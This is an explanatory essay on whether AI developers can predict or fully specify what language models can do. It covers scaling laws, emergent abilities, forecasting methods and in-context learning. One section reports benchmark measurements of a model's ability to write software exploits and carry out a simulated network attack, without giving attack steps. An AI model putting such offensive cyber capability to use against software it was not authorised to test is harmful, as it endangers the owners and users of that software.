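Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 GSM8K problems. It scored 88% with the bare question and 93% with a request to think step by step. As a rough comparison, the same request had added about 30 points for text-davinci-002 in 2022. GPT-4o scored 97% with a stricter prompt that Khan wrote, which limited the model to the numbers and relationships in the problem and told it to ignore common sense. But on the full set of 1,317 problems, a model that Khan identifies as GPT-5 did worse with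 the strict prompt (94.00%) than with the step-by-step request (96.36%), apparently because it applied the rules too literally.

These results need some caution because the strict prompt led by only four problems on GPT-4o and Khan asked each question only once. It is also unclear which model the GPT-5 test used, since Khan names a version dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5. But the broad finding agrees with that of Meincke and colleagues.

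In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. They found that chain-of-thought prompting gave large benefits mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones on other tasks.

Programming and step-by-step reasoning therefore have the same history. People found a weak or hidden ability in a general model, developers saw that it was useful, and they trained for it until it became a capability they advertised, so a list of discovered capabilities goes out of date. The 2025 results don't show that general models no longer have unnoticed abilities, since those tests checked a trick that developers had known about for three years.

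### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills

In the talk that Matuschak quotes, Amodei worried that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it knew was very good at them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

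Anthropic attributed these skills to general gains in coding and reasoning. If that is right, they were discovered capabilities in the sense that training did not aim at them. Anthropic's own testers found them before release, and the company published the results.

There are two skills to keep apart. One is finding a vulnerability, a weakness in a piece of software. The other is writing an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something the software should not allow. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, from Anthropic, admit that when the company announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. Two harder ones appeared over the following weeks, both based on real vulnerabilities that developers had since fixed:

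- ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any of them in the same set-up, though one did so on two with its own special scaffolding.
- ExploitGym uses 898 vulnerabilities in a wider range of software. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 by using the intended weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded on 15.

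Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, so the results call for some care, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts from their test. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

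*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some people had thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch AI thinks they were misled because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and some used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

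The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than the AI tools the maintainers had already used.

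Epoch AI concludes that the claims were not just hype and that the model was a large advance in writing exploits. It also concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. This reading seems fair. Although the skills were unplanned, nobody should have been surprised that a new model was better, because cybersecurity scores had been rising steadily for more than a year. The size of the jump was harder to foresee.

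### Is cyber skill a near neighbour of programming?

One could object that Anthropic had little to discover. Developers now train general models heavily on code, and a model that is good at finding and fixing mistakes in programs already has some of the skills needed to exploit them. On this view, training taught the model skills used in hacking, even if it did not aim at hacking.

The objection seems right, though limited. Drexler's claim was about distant abilities, and neither Mythos Preview nor the older cases refute it. GPT-3's training data included Python and almost certainly worked arithmetic. Every ability these models showed had some trace in their training data, which fits Drexler's argument that a system's information limits what it can do.

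A developer who knows that two skills are closely related can tell which abilities to test for, but not how strong they will be. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could both program, but Opus 4.6 completed 15 of the ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview completed 157. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off. A company running a coding assistant that month could have guessed correctly that its model had some ability to attack software, and still have badly underestimated the next model's ability.

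Deployers have most reason to worry about abilities closely related to the task they specified for the service. Most companies, for example, have little reason to care whether their coding assistant can identify birdsong.

### Photographs and old ciphers

Users have also kept discovering abilities in trained models. In 2025, people began uploading ordinary photographs to reasoning models and asking where they were taken, and the models could often identify the place. The models combined abilities that developers had already built in, such as interpreting images and reasoning in steps, with their knowledge of places. The result was new to many users, and it meant that a holiday photograph could reveal where it was taken even if its owner did not intend that.

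In autumn 2026, people used general models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. AFP (2026), in *'Mixed feelings'*, reported that the engineer Carter Church had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode in six hours an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

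A model can't have memorised the solution to a cipher that nobody had solved, so these results are better evidence of real ability than a high score on an old set of test questions. It is less clear in which sense the ability was "unplanned". Codebreaking draws on languages, history, programming and patient trial and error. General models already had all of these skills to some degree, so Church and the others could be said to have found a new use for them. But a person could have each of those skills and still be bad at solving ciphers, so combining them may count as a separate ability.

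A developer could have measured codebreaking ability before release by giving a model old ciphers with known solutions, if anyone had thought it worth testing. Tomokiyo's list was already online when earlier models were available, so the rush of solutions may be partly due to more people trying, as well as to better models.

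## Could those abilities have been predicted?

Developers could have predicted these abilities only in part. Before training a larger language model, a developer can predict quite accurately how good it will be, on average, at guessing the next token. It is much harder to predict whether the model will be able to write Python or exploit a flaw in a browser. Methods for forecasting single skills have improved since 2022, but they work only for skills that someone has named in advance.

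### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that go into training it. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over a large body of text. Lower is better. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

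L(C) = c / C^γ + h,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and c, γ and h are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. The constant h is a floor that more computation can't lower, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by the same factor. If γ were 0.05, for example, the factor would be 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor.

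Another version separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e.

Here a developer who enlarges the model without adding text soon gains very little, because the second term does not change. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare the resources to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the result. They argue that these laws make it less risky for a company to spend a lot on a large model, because the company can estimate in advance how much better the model will be overall.

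But the loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and that a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00003, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, compare the problem to predicting the weather, which is harder for a given day than for a season.

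The paper's main example is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

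### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against training computation, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the line.

An ability is called emergent because of how it depends on a model's size, regardless of when people discover it. A skill that improves gradually can go unnoticed for years if nobody tests it, while a developer might be watching closely for one that appears suddenly.

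Wei and colleagues listed dozens of cases. One is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training computation. In this case, even experts who had seen the flat results drew the wrong conclusion from them.

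However, the thresholds can change. Wei and colleagues point out that a model trained on better data may acquire an ability at a smaller size.

### Does the jump come from the scoring?

Suppose a question has a ten-token answer, and a tester gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

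| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, but the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. At a per-token accuracy of 0.60, the model would more likely than not score zero on a test with 100 questions, and a tester might conclude that it lacked the ability.

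Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump when an answer counts as correct only if every token is correct. They start from a scaling law in which the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows, so the probability of a correct token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. Raising that probability to the power of the answer's length gives the probability that the whole answer is correct, which appears to jump. They acknowledge that this calculation wrongly treats mistakes as independent, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

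Ganguli and colleagues' addition scores look less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. If each answer had three digits and the model got each one right or wrong independently, a score of 8% would mean about 43% accuracy per digit, and 80% would mean about 93%. That is still a big improvement, but the larger model also had 13 times as many parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and its relatives with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from marking whole answers right or wrong to counting the tokens that would need correcting. The jumps became smooth improvements. When they went back to scoring whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

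They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many claims of emergence were based on. Over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring methods. One was exact match, as in the table, and the other gave a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned its highest probability to the right option. With two options, a model gets no points if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49, and full marks at 0.51. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, would change only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, their jumps disappeared too.

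The researchers also created such jumps on purpose. They used some small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, whose errors fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a cutoff, the networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not show at what size the scores would start to rise.

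Schaeffer said in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly did not claim that language models can't have real ones.

### What the criticism leaves standing

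The criticism seems right about many of the published graphs. But a person who asks for a sum wants every digit to be right, and a program with one wrong token may not run at all. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and it does rise quickly. If a model's ability to write working exploits jumped, the company would be wrong to ignore it on the grounds that the probability of each correct token had improved gradually.

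A smooth curve also helps predict a skill only if someone has thought to measure it. Ganguli and colleagues tried using GPT-3-like models as recommendation systems, with almost no training data for the task, and were surprised that the models got better at it as they grew. Researchers did not usually test large language models for this, so even a gradual improvement could surprise them. Similarly, nobody could have used a curve to predict GPT-3's web page writing unless someone had already measured that skill.

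Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The scores still stayed flat and then rose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real change inside the models, but not that they suddenly became able to do anything useful.

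Pooling questions can also create a jump that the separate groups don't show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how mixing easy and hard questions in one score can hide smoother progress within each group. It recommends trusting a claim of emergence more if it still holds after changes to the scoring, the set of questions and the prompt.

Luck in training is another complication, as it was in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar finding about emergence, in which models of the same kind trained from different seeds fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many seeds can then rise gradually with model size even though hardly any model is near it.

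Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and the others score 10%. If a fifth of runs succeed at one size, the average score is 26%, and if three fifths succeed at a larger size, it is 58%. No model scores 26% or 58%. A developer who can afford only one big training run would want to know the chance of success, and can't work it out from the average without knowing about the two groups.

### Forecasting a skill that someone has named

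Early graphs were misleading partly because they had very few points. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. Training more models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used models that other people had already trained.

They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. The scores were so closely related that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first number, which is roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. If S stands for a model's three numbers, the researchers predict its accuracy on some new task with

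accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α),

where σ is an S-shaped curve, β says how much each number matters for the task, and α moves the curve left or right. Within a family of models, S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, which is why computation alone is a poor guide when comparing them.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 weaker models and predicted the results of the 30 stronger ones. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the formula only to much weaker models, because too many of the 47 could already do the sums. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from computation alone. The researchers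 published their formulas in May 2024 and then tested them on 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1-405B. Those predictions were also accurate.

This is strong evidence that many supposedly unpredictable skills are predictable. But the method predicts a strong model's score on a new task from that model's scores on the standard tests. If the model does not exist yet, its developer has to estimate those scores first, which adds another source of error.

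Ruan and colleagues could also predict from weak models how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones on school-level word problems. A developer in 2021 could perhaps have made the same forecast, but only after thinking of the prompt.

What if every existing model is still at chance? Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

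score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is about what guessing would score, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. The method is to fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data D, fit a curve for how E depends on D, and extend it back to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. This predicts how low a model's pretraining loss must be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

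They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using saved copies from different points in training. They fitted the curve only to the models with 3 billion parameters, and used those with 7 and 13 billion to check the prediction. On all four tests it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in units of loss, which was their standard for success. They then removed the better 3-billion models to see how early they could have made the prediction:

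- For MMLU, they could predict the threshold with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model needed.
- For the GSM8K word problems, the figure was 3.9 times, though one prediction in between narrowly failed.
- For CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it was 2.3 times.
- For CommonsenseQA, it was 1.9 times.

These margins are useful but small. Google's largest PaLM model took about nine times as much computation as its second-largest, so a method that could predict abilities only up to four times the computation could have missed one that appeared in between. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions for models with about a thousand times the computation, but for skills that smaller models already showed. Performance is much easier to extrapolate once it has started to improve.

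They also made a prediction for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the estimate.

They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the weak model already has, or it may speed up the development of one it lacks. If the first is true, some models that score at chance have hidden abilities, and fine-tuning is a way to find abilities as well as forecast them.

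Research in 2026 has not settled how reliable such forecasts can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, as long as the mixture of training data stays the same. But a particular ability does not always change predictably with loss, and it can even get worse as loss improves. Forecasts would therefore be most reliable when a developer keeps the same data mixture and only makes the model bigger. Consistent with this, Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data and found that the second started to do well on MMLU earlier.

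Training after pretraining makes abilities even harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which power laws predicted test scores well under controlled conditions, but notes that models with similar amounts of pretraining vary widely once developers have refined them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to do without a fixed formula, and still describes reliably predicting particular abilities as a challenge. Developers now get much of their progress from refinement, so a forecast based on pretraining alone probably misses a good deal of it.

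### Steady totals and uneven skills

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows how much smoother overall progress can look than progress in one skill. In October 2026, five leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 166 and 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call this a notable jump, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, but it was only five points above the previous record.

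Over six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty it won only 17%, and most of the other models tested won almost none. Winning a run takes a long series of good choices, so the rapid rise in wins may be another case of gradual improvement looking sudden under an all-or-nothing score. The models' overall scores alone would have given little basis for predicting either result.

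Cybersecurity results can be just as uneven. The Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity, slightly below Claude Mythos Preview's 165. In Epoch AI's experiments, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, though they thought better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Neither browser's maker could have learned from a single cybersecurity score whether its own product was at risk.

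Even the overall trend has changed unexpectedly. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the index's rate of increase roughly doubled at that point because of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models accelerated similarly only in late 2025. If so, a forecaster who extended the industry's trend in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress, and one who applied the new trend to every company would have predicted too much for Anthropic before late 2025.

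A high overall score can also make people expect too much. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test that included the two models then at the top of the index. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

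## Why does learning from the prompt resist a complete specification?

A developer cannot completely specify what a language model can do, because some of its abilities come from the prompt, which someone else writes after the developer has finished. The forecasting methods described above work only for skills named in advance, and a user can invent a new skill in every prompt.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, describe in-context learning as using the input text to specify a task. The model receives an instruction, some worked examples or both, and completes further cases by predicting what comes next. This prompt teaches an invented rule:

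> lamp → amplo
> chair → hairco
> bread → readbo
> stone →

The rule is to move the first letter to the end and add an "o", so the right continuation is "toneso". That word is nowhere in the prompt and probably nowhere in the training data. If the first three lines had instead been "lamp → pm", "chair → ri" and "bread → da", the right continuation of the same last line would be "en", the last two letters in reverse.

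OpenAI usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, which was as many as would fit in the prompt. The tests included removing stray symbols from words and using a made-up word in a sentence after seeing one definition. Larger models gained more from each added example.

Examples do not always teach the model something new. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. One trivia question rarely contains the answer to another, so the examples probably just showed what kind of answer the testers wanted. In the invented word game, the model can learn the rule only from the examples.

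### One set of weights, many functions

Let θ stand for a model's weights, c for the context (instructions, examples and documents), x for the particular input and y for the output. Then

y = f_θ(c, x).

If the model picks its tokens at random, y is a set of probabilities over possible outputs. After release the weights stay fixed. Fixing the context as well leaves a function of the input alone:

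g_c(x) = f_θ(c, x).

In the word game, the function the model applies to "stone" returns "toneso" in one context and "en" in the other. To specify the model completely, a developer would have to describe the function g_c for every possible context c.

There are a great many of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

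With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Some models accept a million tokens, which raises the number to 10^5,000,000. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

This calculation rules out testing every prompt, but a huge number of inputs is an obstacle to a complete specification only if no short rule covers them. There are about 10^40 ways to choose two 20-digit numbers, and nobody has tested a calculator on all of them, yet "it multiplies them" specifies the right answer in every case. Most of the 10^5,000 prompts are also gibberish.

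The model's behaviour must be quite regular, because its weights are tiny compared with a list of answers to every prompt. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Together with the software that runs them, these parameters completely specify the model, but nobody can read them and see whether it can translate Greek. A deployer wants a description that is short, readable and complete, and whether one exists depends on how in-context learning works.

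The division between c and x is also only the deployer's convention, because the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. A translation company may treat its instructions as the context and the customer's text as the input, but a customer can change which task the model does by putting instructions or examples in the text box, as people did with Google Translate.

### How a model learns from its prompt

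The best-understood mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 review, describes induction heads as a circuit of two heads that completes a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Zorble, and later the word "Mrs" comes up again:

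1. A head in an earlier layer has added to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Zorble" carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer finds the earlier position whose record matches, which is that of "Zorble".
3. The later head copies "Zorble" forward and makes it more likely as the next token.

After seeing [A][B] … [A], the model predicts [B], even when the pattern includes a name that was never in the training data. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads can do this with unfamiliar material as long as the early part of the text is a fair guide to the later part. The paper's larger claim is that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models.

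Experiments on simple tasks support this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance, so it presumably had some other way to learn. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

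*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines when induction heads form in a simplified network trained on a minimal task. Three dimensions of the network's weights accounted for the appearance of the head. The training time needed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would take about four times as long. No one can predict nearly as exactly when a skill such as programming will appear.

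A model with induction heads will tend to continue a repeated sequence, which justifies a short specification for prompts of that kind. Induction heads explain less about the word game, where the model has to construct the answer rather than copy it. The 2024 review allows for looser matching, in which the earlier pattern only resembles the current one, but the looser the match, the harder it is to predict which prompts the mechanism will cover.

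A different explanation starts from the training text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that documents hang together over long stretches. A model that has worked out what kind of document it is reading will predict the rest better. On their account, a model given several examples infers the concept that they share, in the same way, and then continues in line with it. If k stands for a possible concept, then

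P(y | c, x) = Σ P(k | c, x) · P(y | k, c, x),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The examples matter because they change P(k | c, x), the probability of each concept.

Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model at first gives the letter-moving rule a probability of 1%, and each example is 100 times as likely under the rule as under the alternatives. After one example, the odds in its favor are 100 to 99, or about even. After two, they are 10,000 to 99, a probability of about 99%.

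Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with this kind of structure, and the networks learned from their prompts without being explicitly trained to do so. The order of the examples affected the results, and sometimes the networks did better with no examples. Larger networks also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so the finding that models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities may not hold, at least for abilities that depend on the prompt.

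If in-context learning only selects among concepts that the model acquired in training, then a list of those concepts would provide much of a specification. The list would be very long, and concepts combine, but it would describe something fixed. A third account, which makes specification harder, holds that the network's layers carry out a learning procedure on the examples, as a statistics program does when it fits a line to data. Given the pairs (1, 5), (2, 7) and (3, 9), such a network would work out that y = 2x + 3 and answer 23 for x = 10, without having stored that line beforehand.

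Even this would not rule out a specification. "It fits the best straight line" describes what a line-fitting program does with any set of data. A large language model is harder to specify because it may use many procedures, and nobody has a list of them or knows which one a given prompt will trigger.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from scratch or recognised ones it had seen in training. One way to separate the two is to attach wrong labels to the examples, such as "negative" to positive film reviews. A model that only recognises the task should go on labelling reviews correctly, while one that learns from the examples should start to copy the wrong labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) takes a middle position. Both probably happen, in proportions that vary with the task and the model,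 which makes it hard to state a single rule.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a newly documented language that models had not been trained on. Tanzer and colleagues reported in *Machine Translation from One Book* that a model could translate between Kalamang and English after receiving a grammar book in its prompt. The Gemini team at Google ran a similar test. If a model can learn a language this way, no list of languages drawn up before release can be complete.

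Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book helped models translate. They thought the earlier tests were weak because there were only 50 short, easy sentences for each direction, and because the rater in Google's test was not fluent in Kalamang and was also rating their own translations. They combined the sentences into one set of 100 and split the 500-page book into its example translations and its explanations of grammar. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the characters and words of a translation match a reference translation.

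| What the prompt contained | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material on Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's example translations | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The example translations alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English and nearly as well for translating into Kalamang. When the researchers laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss, the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, which almost closed the gap. They could also predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt. The book's explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained.

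More examples did not always improve translation. Prompting with a plain list of all the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs scored 26.6 into Kalamang, well below the 38.9 from a few examples chosen for each word. A small translation model fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs scored 34.2, about as well as Gemini with the whole book.

This makes the original result less impressive as an example of learning by study. Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have learned Kalamang mostly by matching words and phrases, while a person with the book would also have learned something from the explanations. But the model could use grammar presented in a more suitable form. It was best at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when given both the examples and a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order.

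The reanalysis makes little difference to whether developers can list a model's abilities. The model could barely translate any Kalamang without help, but it could produce rough translations when given about 800 tokens of well-chosen examples. Any user could have supplied those examples, which would fit on two or three pages.

The reanalysis does make the ability more predictable in one respect, because a tester who knows how many of the relevant words a prompt contains can estimate how good the translation will be. This counts as a specification, but it covers only one model and one kind of task, and it depends on that number of words, which the developer can't know in advance.

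### How far does it reach now?

Translating Kalamang needs a lot of vocabulary but little reasoning. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets harder problems. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. The contexts contained material that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or the results of an experiment. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the ten models averaged 17.2%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

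In one task, the prompt included a manual for a delivery drone, and the user wanted to skip the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace request that the manual required, as well as the drone's number and destination.

A model again had to meet every criterion to solve a task. Tasks had an average of 16.6 criteria, so a model that met each one with a probability of 0.92, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

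The results were also irregular, which matters more for specification. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that required applying written regulations, while most models solved under 15% of the tasks that introduced a new mathematical system. One model's scores differed by more than 25 percentage points between legal tasks that set out rules to look up and those that set out a case calling for judgement. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse overall than GPT-5.1. Nobody could have predicted these differences from a statement that the models can learn from context.

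Everyday material was no easier. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material such as long group chats and scattered records of someone's habits, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of tasks. Both tests predate the current models, so these scores probably understate what a deployer would find today.

In a more recent test, Epoch AI has models play ten games in a row of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game with 21 possible objectives, and counts only the last two. The model's weights don't change, but it can keep notes, and the system condenses the record of play when it grows too long. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 games.

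That changed within months. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a page Epoch AI keeps up to date, compares models given eight practice games with models given none. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with practice than without it in one set-up, and other leading models were achieving two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

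In a game that Epoch AI used as a test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered how to use one card to bypass much of the difficulty. The best human player had seen the card's full potential, but earlier models had played it without recognising this. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would measure broader learning. Although the organisers knew the game well and had chosen the rules, they still learned which card to ban by watching a model use it.

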